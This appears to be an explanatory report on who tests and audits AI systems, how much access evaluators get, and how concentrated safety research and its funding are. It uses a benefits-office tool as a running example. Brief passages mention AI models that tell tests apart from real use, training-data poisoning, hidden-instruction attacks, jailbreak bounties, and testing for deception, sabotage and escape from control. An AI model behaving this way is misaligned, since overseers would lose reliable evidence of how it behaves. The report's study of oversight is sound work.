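# Who Tests AI Systems, and Whether Public Bodies Can Inspect the AI They Adopt

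## What does it mean to inspect an AI system, and who is in a position to do it?

Inspecting an AI system means using planned tests and the records behind it to find out what it does and whether that is good enough for the job. Public bodies increasingly need to do this, as ministries, councils, hospitals and police forces use AI to score benefit claims, choose tax returns for closer review, match faces and draft letters. Some of these are narrow tools, of a kind governments have used for years, that turn a fixed list of facts about a person into a score. Others are built on general-purpose models, the large trained networks behind chatbots, which a few companies produce and many other firms build into products. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study of what vendors tell American local governments, notes that public agencies buy most of their AI from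 private vendors rather than developing it themselves. This raises the questions of how few organisations can test these systems properly and what that leaves a public body able to find out for itself about a tool it adopts.

Suppose a benefits office buys a tool from a software supplier. The tool reads each disability support claim and the letters and medical notes attached to it, writes a half-page summary for the caseworker, and flags some claims for investigation. The supplier rents access to the model that reads the claims from a large AI developer rather than training its own. It has added its own written instructions, a store of benefit rules, and a scoring step that raises the flags.

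### Models, systems, evaluations and audits

In this case, the model is the trained network that the developer rents out. The system is that model together with the supplier's instructions, the rule store, the scoring step, the office's case files and the caseworkers who read the summaries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a system more narrowly, as one or more models combined with other components such as a chat interface. The broader definition is more useful for a public body, because a summary does good or harm only when somebody acts on it.

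An evaluation is a planned test of what a model or system can do, tends to do, or gets wrong. For example, the office could run a batch of old claims through the tool and compare the flags with what investigators eventually found. An audit is a check against stated criteria by someone who reports the result to others. The criteria might come from a data protection law or from the supplier's own promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the companies with the most capable models, distinguishes measuring a system from verifying a particular claim about it. Under the proposal, auditors would do both, and would also read board minutes and interview staff.

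Many people use the word "audit" loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that cover more than the model. Fewer than half used the term "auditor", and most of those did not indicate the auditor's position or qualifications. A supplier's assurance that its tool has passed an audit therefore means little until the office learns who did the audit, against which criteria, and with what access.

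Who pays for an evaluation also matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-party evaluation, where the developer tests its own product, from second-party evaluation by contractors and third-party evaluation by people with no commercial tie to the developer. It describes third parties as more numerous and varied, as well as more independent. But these terms are not always used this way. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a paper on grading auditors' independence, most "third-party" audits of algorithms come from firms that the audited organisation pays, which the California report's definitions would make second-party.

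To be independent, an evaluator needs more than freedom from the developer's money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds that an evaluator must be free to choose its methods and publish its findings, and must be able to run the tests, repeat them and keep doing so over time. If the supplier invites the benefits office to contribute fifty sample claims to a demonstration that the supplier designs, runs and scores, the office has taken part in an evaluation but has not carried one out.

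### What a tester can open

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the tester examine the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the code, the training data and internal records. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) puts the documents and data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because an auditor can learn a good deal from a developer's own test findings without access to the weights.

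*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, because it lets the tester query the system under audit directly and repeatedly. The office could submit an old claim, change the claimant's country of birth, and submit it again to see whether a flag appears. The result would be better evidence of whether country of birth affects flagging than a supplier's brochure.

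The office could not learn this way how the tool treats combinations that nobody thought to try. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about general-purpose models, which have far too many possible inputs to sample. It adds that safeguards on the released version can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on the number of queries can leave a tester with too few results for statistical confidence. Casper and colleagues point out that a tester who has the weights can look for failures more directly, by using stronger attacks or training the model further.

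"Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access, but the term has two meanings. Brundage and colleagues use it for a partial view into the model, such as the raw scores used to calculate its output probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to the logs, instructions and stored documents around the model, but not the weights. The supplier of the benefits tool would have those logs and instructions, and the office might too if its contract gave it the right to them.

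### The chain of possible inspectors

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering customers towards a fraudulent product. The model's owner can check whether poisoned training data caused it. The firm can trace the logs and the documents that the assistant retrieved, but it cannot look inside the model. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause from them, with much lower confidence. The benefits tool involves more than three parties, and each sees a different part of it.

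The developer knows a great deal about the model but almost nothing about the office that uses it. It knows what data went into training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this stays undisclosed. The developer doesn't know who claims disability support in this district or whether caseworkers read past the summary. It also has a product to sell, and Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure that release dates can put on a company's own safety team.

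Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in testing advanced models, can correct for some of that. When a developer shows them non-public material, it is usually under a one-off contract, and the developer can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the evaluators publish. Researchers without such a contract work from the public product. Bommasani and colleagues report that its terms of service often forbid safety research, and that researchers who do it anyway risk a ban. Neither group has access to the supplier's scoring step or the office's files.

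An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced models and researches how to test them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes these institutes as public auditors. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, so they can see things that the public cannot. But they examined the developer's model, so even a government with an excellent institute can have a benefits office that knows nothing about the AI tool it uses.

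The office deals directly with the supplier, which wrote the instructions and the scoring step and can read the logs, but has no more access to the weights than anyone else. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed copies of a 23-question form that American state and local governments ask AI vendors to fill in. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 22 disclosed little or nothing about training data. One vendor offered "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without saying what the test contained. Salesmanship partly explains these omissions, as do fears of lawsuits and competitors. Some suppliers may not know the answers, since Davis and colleagues found that firms building on other companies' models often lack information about those models.

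Of everyone in the chain, only the office has access to the claimants, years of past decisions, the appeals, the complaints, and caseworkers whom a manager can watch at work. Whether it can use these depends on its staff and contract rights.

A state auditor comes later and can usually demand the office's records and compare what the office did with what the law required, but there will be no test results if the office never tested the tool. Courts may order disclosure, generally for one claimant's case at a time. Journalists rely on leaks, records requests and people who believe the office has treated them wrongly. Bommasani and colleagues note that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot harm from a technology. But a records request can return only what an agency holds. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study by Brauneis and Goodman, who sent requests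 to 42 American agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic facts about their algorithms, such as the training data or the inputs behind a decision.

### Why a good result for the model does not settle the matter

Even if the developer's model had the highest score on every published test of reading and reasoning, the office would still not know whether its tool works.

One problem with such tests is that they measure general abilities. For a narrow tool, an evaluator can define the inputs, collect the true outcomes and count the errors. A general-purpose model has no single task on which to count errors, so evaluators test broad capabilities. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes the link between those capabilities and a particular real task as "often quite tenuous".

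Faults can also arise where one part of a system feeds another. Davis and colleagues give the example of a commercial language model that summarises patient records for a second system, which predicts clinical risk. The benefits tool works the same way. A claimant might explain in a letter that her hours vary because of her illness, and the summary might leave this out while being accurate in everything it includes. The scoring step, working from the summary, would then flag her case for erratic earnings. The summariser could pass an accuracy test and the scoring step could do well on full case files, so the fault would show only when someone tested the two together. Few people run such tests. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

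Who claims from the office matters as well. Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 are fraudulent or mistaken, and the tool catches 180 of those. If its false positive rate, the share of sound claims it flags, is 5%, it also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound claims, so nearly three in four of the 670 flagged claimants have done nothing wrong. The rate can also be much higher for one group than the overall 5%. If 1,000 of the sound claims come from people writing in a second language and the tool flags 150 of them, the rate is 15% for that group and under 4% for everyone else. No test of the model alone could produce these figures, because they depend on who claims from this office and on where the supplier set the threshold for a flag.

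There is evidence that AI systems can do well on tests and still fail in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models, after extra training to sound warm, became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. In another study, models with strong test scores still produced unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) reports that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the systems.

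Developers increasingly test more than the bare model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends evaluating a product whole, including search and other built-in tools, because outsiders can no longer separate the pieces. That is sensible, but the product is still only one component of the office's system, and the same paper calls for separate tests of the workflows in which an organisation plans to use it. Even then, the office has to be careful about what it is measuring. If investigations fall after the tool is introduced, the cause may be a change in how caseworkers divide their time. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) warns that people readily credit or blame the model for the effects of workflow and incentives.

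### Why the office still needs the tests it cannot repeat

The office can't rely entirely on its own tests. Trials on old claims will not show whether somebody tampered with the training data, or how the model responds to a document containing hidden instructions of a kind the office has never seen. Answering those questions requires access to the model's internals, as well as specialists and computing power that a benefits office could hardly pay for.

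The office's own results can also go out of date without its knowledge. A developer may update the model without announcing it, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that an outsider can then no longer reproduce an earlier result. The supplier may have no more control over such changes than the office does. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning and could object only through an online form.

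Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too, and that government agencies could rely on shared independent audits instead of each attempting its own. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound because it would make little sense for every benefits office to examine the same model separately. They add that high-risk settings also need their own assessments. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes model-level tests before release a less reliable guide to behaviour afterwards.

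Applications in health, finance, education and other fields rely on a small number of models, so a flaw that a model's testers miss can reach every office that has bought a product built on that model. Each office might carefully test the product on its own claimants and still rely on the same few people to have looked inside the model.

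## Who does AI safety research, and how concentrated is it?

AI safety researchers study how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Some work on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Others design tests, examine what happens inside a trained network, or look for bias and security holes. Universities publish more of this work than companies do, but the few companies that build the leading models have far more influence over the field. Most of those companies' research is about the models themselves, and little of it covers what happens when a hospital or a benefits office uses one.

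### Papers and citations

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and judged that 1,178 were about safety and reliability.

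They started from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no Anthropic papers, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites. They used a second list of words, including "bias", "risk" and "testing", to pick out possible safety papers, and an OpenAI language model then rejected about two-thirds of those. A language model also assigned each remaining paper to one of eight categories, based only on its title and abstract. These assignments are therefore approximate, especially for papers that could reasonably belong in two categories.

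Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half the paper and half its citations. The universities had 795 safety papers and the companies 383 before this adjustment, and 438 and 255 after it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, each drew far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities. The pattern was similar across generative AI research, where Google DeepMind's 69,453 citations exceeded those of the top four universities combined. OpenAI averaged 278 citations per paper, compared with 24 for Stanford.

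Company papers still had a citation advantage when Strauss and colleagues used a regression to account for topic, since companies might work on more popular subjects. A company paper had up to about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with at most 1 to 2% for a university paper.

A citation shows only that another researcher thought a paper worth mentioning, and papers about a widely used product will collect many citations whatever their quality. A single paper can also change the totals substantially. One OpenAI paper, on training models to follow instructions, had about 13,000 citations and seems to have been left out of the data by accident. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total for all generative AI research by nearly three-quarters. That error understates the companies' lead, though, so it gives no reason to doubt that they have the greater influence.

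### What the companies study

The companies' most influential safety work is on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities do most of the research on ethics and bias, including unexplained differences in how a model treats people of different races, incomes or languages. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to sort the testing papers and estimated that only 15 to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use. The proportion was about the same for companies and universities.

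They then searched all the generative AI papers, including those not about safety, for words related to high-stakes uses and risks. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched. The table gives their counts, adjusted for authorship, and the rates per 1,000 papers calculated from those counts.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 | Companies, per 1,000 |
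|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

These counts are probably too low. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed papers that mentioned only patients or diagnosis. Even so, a few dozen papers on medical settings in five years is very few for institutions of this size. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued one chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

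Even in neglected subjects, company papers can be cited more than university papers. The nine company papers on medical settings had 1,239 citations in total, compared with 880 for the 53 university papers. A hospital would find more university research on the tools it uses, but other researchers are more likely to be building on the company papers.

The study has two further gaps that matter for public bodies. Its searches for high-stakes uses had no category for benefits, tax or policing, so it does not measure how much research exists on those. It also included only papers that mention generative AI or a related term, which leaves out most research on the older scoring tools that governments use to pick out claims or tax returns.

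### Other countries

Strauss and colleagues chose the eleven institutions for their prominence, so their figures cannot show what share of the world's safety research these institutions produce. The sample leaves out the non-profit testers, the state institutes and every university outside the United States.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page, from a research group at Georgetown University, counts English-language AI safety articles published between 2019 and 2024. American organisations had an author on 21% of them. China comes second with 12%, followed by Germany with 5% and the United Kingdom and India with 4% each. Among highly cited articles, the American share rises to 30% and the Chinese share to 16%. Some articles lack information on where the authors work, so the true shares are probably higher, and counting only articles in English must leave out some Chinese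 research.

The Observatory defines safety much more broadly. Its American total of 11,829 articles implies about 56,000 worldwide, nearly fifty times the number in the Strauss sample. The engineering company Robert Bosch is among the ten companies with the most articles, which suggests the count includes much work on vehicles and machinery. The research is fairly spread out under this definition. Carnegie Mellon published the most, with 646 articles, or just over 1% of the total, and only two of the ten most prolific organisations are companies. But those two companies average more citations per article than any of the other eight, which are universities and research institutes. Company research therefore gets more attention per paper in both samples, even though the samples are quite different.

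China is catching up with the United States in AI safety publishing. The Observatory found that the number of Chinese safety articles grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for American ones. China started from a low base. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported earlier figures from the same group, in which safety made up 5% of American AI papers between 2017 and 2021 but only 1% of Chinese ones.

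Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, keeps a narrower and more recent count in its database of Chinese research on the safety of frontier models. According to *Nathan Goes to China*, a 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, the database shows Chinese output rising from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. The host guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month, a range too wide to show whether China is behind, or by how much. According to the episode, China's safety researchers are mostly in universities, and the country has no equivalent of the American non-profits that specialise in AI safety.

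### How many people do the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time-equivalent workers worldwide in September 2025, with another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Three years earlier, its author estimated 300 and 100. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one in these figures.

The estimate is what the post calls an "intuitive guess", based on the staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research of every organisation known to work on the subject. The technical list has 67 active organisations, most with ten people or fewer. The largest is Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50 people. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15.

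Readers of the post thought the company figures were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The author agreed that the method could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time. Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and suggested the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%.

This method probably undercounts universities in particular, because a professor who supervises two safety projects among many others does not work at a "safety organisation". The technical list includes only one research group in China, at Peking University. It omits Tsinghua University, which the Emerging Technology Observatory ranks second in the world for safety articles.

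A later estimate of company staff is much higher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, roughly estimated how many people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises the column, the total was about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the earlier estimate had found 15. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the two counts probably define safety work differently.

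Replacing the earlier figures for the same companies with the column's would raise the technical total from about 600 to nearly 900, and the companies' share from about a seventh to two-fifths. Both estimates are rough. But by any of these counts, the world's specialists would fit in a large secondary school, and a ministry that wanted to hire a few would be competing with some of the richest companies.

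### Who pays

Companies pay for their own safety teams, but much of the money for other AI safety research comes from a few donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025. The next largest donors it lists were Longview with $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $35 million and Macroscopic with $30 million. Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of the four donors' total. Manifund warns that many of its figures are best guesses and that the same money can be counted twice when one funder gives through another.

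Different grants to an organisation often come from the same small circle of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the main supporters of one non-profit research group, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a fund that AI companies helped to set up. Even a group with five funders would have trouble replacing the largest of them.

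That last fund, the AI Safety Fund, pays for research outside the companies, including independent tests. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charities contributed to it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, a separate body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until the institute began to wind down in 2025. The Forum, which those four companies founded, then took over.

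Companies also help fund research that governments organise. Britain's institute, UK AISI, leads the Alignment Project, which has awarded its first 60 grants and has £27 million in total. Its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The companies' funding gives outside researchers more to spend, and it doesn't mean the companies choose the results. But a government may need to pay alone for research that the companies would rather not see.

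Funding may become less concentrated in one foundation. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast that in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, would give about $250 million to AI safety and Macroscopic would give $100 million. If the OpenAI Foundation gives that much, one of the field's largest donors will be a foundation whose wealth depends on an AI developer's success.

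Donors' interests also affect which subjects get attention. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund as concerned with global catastrophic risks, and reports that 86% of its $34 million in 2025 funding went to AI. A donor who worries most about catastrophe has good reason to fund alignment research and tests of dangerous abilities, but less reason to fund a study of wrongly flagged benefit claims, even though that study might cost much less.

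### Why so much of the work is in companies

The share of new AI PhD graduates who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023. Companies can offer higher pay than universities, and they compete hard with one another for the best-known researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was using contract clauses to keep some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months.

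Pay does not explain every move. Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and complained that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. But a move from one developer to another does not increase the number of researchers outside the companies. Strauss and colleagues note that experts also move back to universities, but that university and company researchers write surprisingly few papers together.

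Companies also have the computing power. A researcher may have to train and compare several versions of a model to find out whether a change in training makes it more honest. A developer can do this on the machines it already uses to build its products. A university team would usually have to use a smaller model, and the result might not hold for larger ones.

Access matters even more, because grants can't buy it. Developers can study a model before its release and track how its behaviour changes during training. They also have logs of what users ask, as well as incident reports. Outsiders get little of this, and recently they have been getting less. A Fudan University commentary on the 2026 AI Index reports that the average score on an index of developers' openness fell from 58 to 40. Strauss and colleagues found that published research had also declined, especially steeply at Google DeepMind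 between 2023 and 2024. They cite reporting that the company may have held work back for competitive reasons.

### Could anyone else do it?

The companies can make a good case for their central role. If a new training method causes a model to deceive its users, the people running the training could notice first, and only they can correct the problem before release. Outside researchers can study models whose weights are public, and this has produced much useful work on how networks function internally, but they can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer shares it. Moving all alignment research to universities would put it further from the systems it is supposed to fix.

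Access explains the companies' lead in alignment fairly well, but it does much less to explain why they neglect other subjects. Anyone with an account can test whether a released chatbot treats patients differently by race, which is one reason universities do so much of the work on bias. Where usage data would help, the companies have it. If access were the main obstacle, they should be publishing more than universities about medical use and misinformation, but their rate is less than half as high.

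Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. Detailed logs might reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation, and a company that publishes such findings could give evidence to people who want to sue it. The figures on accuracy fit this explanation quite well. Companies publish on invented facts and coding errors at about twice the rate of universities. Customers notice these faults, and companies can advertise that they have reduced them.

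But incentives can't fully explain this pattern. Universities have no chatbot to protect, yet only 6% of their papers covered the high-stakes subjects. The two groups published on persuasion and flattery at about the same low rate. Strauss and colleagues also point to the influence of people who worry about human extinction, whose ideas shaped early alignment research and then spread to university centres. That history seems right. Whether this influence was a mistake depends on how likely one thinks extinction is, and counting papers can't settle that. Another, simpler reason may be that a researcher can test a model from a desk in an afternoon, while studying how a hospital uses one requires the hospital's permission and perhaps a year of someone's time.

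The companies could reasonably reply that they do study their products in use but cannot publish everything, because the logs contain things people told a chatbot in confidence. Strauss and colleagues, who work on a project that campaigns for more disclosure, propose giving approved academics small, privacy-protected samples and letting accredited auditors see more. That would help research on chatbots that the public uses directly.

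It would help less with tools like the one in the benefits office. Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study patterns in conversations without exposing individual users. When Strauss and colleagues wrote in 2025, Clio covered people using Anthropic's own app but not businesses that connect their software to the model, as the benefits supplier does. Adding those businesses would let researchers see the claimants' letters and the summaries the tool produces, but they would still need the office's case files to learn whether a summary led to a wrong decision.

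## Who evaluates AI models, and how independent are they of the developers?

Developers do much of the testing of their own models. Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary customer, but outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one or to read the records behind it. The outsiders with the most access to a model are therefore often the ones who depend most on its developer's goodwill.

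### The evaluators

Developers test their own models during training and before release, and publish some of the results in a "system card" or "model card". These tests can be demanding. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI checked whether the model could diagnose 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, a test that no outsider could have set. Other developers publish much less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found no mention of testing a model's ability to do AI research in documents from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology and has firm views on how these companies should behave, but its record of who tested what is unusually detailed and draws partly on a survey that five of the companies answered.

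Developers also bring in outside evaluators. These include large consultancies and specialist firms such as Irregular, which tests models' hacking ability. METR, a non-profit, studies what AI agents can do and whether they might escape their developers' control. Apollo Research tests for deception and sabotage. State institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models. The table shows the outside pre-release tests that the institute had recorded by June 2026.

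| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access to the model | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, British and American institutes | Version without training to refuse requests | Two to three weeks |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | British institute | Unreleased version, with its full written reasoning | Not stated |
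| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Version with safety filters off | Two to three weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Version without training to refuse requests | Not stated |

Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests, and the institute found none on record for the other four companies. Apollo Research worked on three of the four models in the table, and Irregular and SecureBio on two each. This overlap helps the evaluators compare rival companies' models, but a weakness in one evaluator's methods could affect several developers at once.

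Members of the public also test models, sometimes for prize money. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first technique that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on all five questions in a biology set. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for similar findings. Both companies make participants sign confidentiality agreements, so someone who finds a serious flaw may be unable to tell anyone else about it. Google lets researchers decide when to publish but expects notice. xAI pays for ordinary security bugs but excludes problems with the model's behavior.

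### What developers and outsiders report

University researchers mostly evaluate models after release and publish their findings. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares this outside work with what developers publish. It covers 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, such as research papers and public rankings. Third parties alone produced 211 of the later sources, and developers alone produced 17. In the other 20, developers tested rivals' models alongside their own.

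The researchers looked for reporting on seven social impacts: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored the reporting on each from 0 to 3. A report scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail for a reader to make sense of it.

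Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The scale measures how much detail a report contains, so a badly designed test with a full description would still score 3. Some of the gap also comes from how the researchers gathered their sources. They searched for outside papers on each of the seven subjects and apparently scored each paper only on what it covered, since third parties could hardly have averaged 2.64 if a paper about bias had received zeros for the other six. Developers' reports did receive zeros for whatever they left out. The figures are good evidence that developers leave out a great deal and that outsiders who publish on a subject usually explain their work, but much weaker evidence that outsiders cover everything the developers miss. Hardly any outsider had published on the working conditions of labellers and moderators, for example, and only 8% of the developers' release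 reports mentioned them.

Developers used to report more about environmental cost and bias. The average score on environmental cost fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the same quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next. These averages are volatile because different companies release models in different quarters, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta published detailed results on bias with its first two Llama models, but only vague remarks with the latest release in the sample.

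Interviews with ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models suggest some reasons. One company interviewee said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay", and that tests often run only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or are legally required. Another said companies report nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but the attitudes fit the figures. Developers report most consistently on offensive content, which embarrasses their business customers, and they have reported on environmental impact before, so they know how to do it.

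Outsiders can't make up for all of this. A university team can test a chatbot for bias, but it can't work out from the answers how much electricity the training used or what the labellers earned. Outsiders also mainly test American models, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues think this is because those models are popular, but acknowledge that their own decision to study prominent models may exaggerate the pattern. An agency that chooses a little-known model, perhaps because it handles a local language well, will probably find fewer independent tests of it.

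The study left out joint tests by METR, Apollo Research and the British institute because these concern subjects such as biological weapons. Some of its authors disclose that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample. The study is still more relevant to the benefits office than most research on dangerous abilities, since the office has more reason to worry about unequal treatment of claimants than about weapons.

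### Testing by invitation

Once a developer invites an evaluator to test a model before release, the two have to agree on which version the evaluator will use, how long it will have access, how many queries it can run and what it can publish.

Safeguards can hide what a model can do, so an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities needs a copy that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. OpenAI and Meta provided such copies, while Google switched off the relevant filters. None of the three reported letting an evaluator train the model further or examine its weights. All three limited the number of queries evaluators could make, though the limits were higher than those for ordinary customers. Google also made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, so evaluators may have tested a slightly different model from the one customers received.

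Developers keep considerable control over publication. OpenAI's evaluators can publish freely about a released model, but they need approval to publish results obtained before its release, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes in its system cards. Google writes its own summary of what its evaluators found.

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), evaluators described harsher conditions. Some had only days to test a model, when they had once had weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit, so they could not finish large tests in time. This does not necessarily contradict the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute, because the survey asked for the longest period any evaluator had received, and one evaluator might have three weeks while another has three days.

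Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short deadlines and limited connections arise because the arrangement is voluntary. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Even without a threat from the developer, an evaluator that knows its future access depends on the relationship has a reason to soften a criticism or choose a less awkward test, and readers of the published report cannot easily tell whether it did.

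Evaluators that criticise a developer do not always lose their access. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic risk report and said it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the small sample and vague questions in a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Five months later Anthropic announced that it was giving METR much deeper access. But METR is well known and takes no money from Anthropic, and a small firm with one large customer might be more cautious.

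The law is beginning to make outside scrutiny less voluntary. California and New York require large developers releasing a model to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, although a developer can comply by saying that none were. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use qualified outside evaluators, unless they can show that a model is as safe as an existing one or cannot find an evaluator after a reasonable search. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check that they have complied with their own safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will manage severe risks.

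The value of such an audit depends on what the company has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development. An auditor could confirm that a company had kept every promise in such a framework and still know little about whether its models were safe.

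### What a full audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues propose much more thorough audits of the leading developers. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole company, including its computers and decision-making, because a model can do damage even if no customer uses it.

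The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of frontier models.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
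- **AAL-3** takes still less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would allow an auditor to rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

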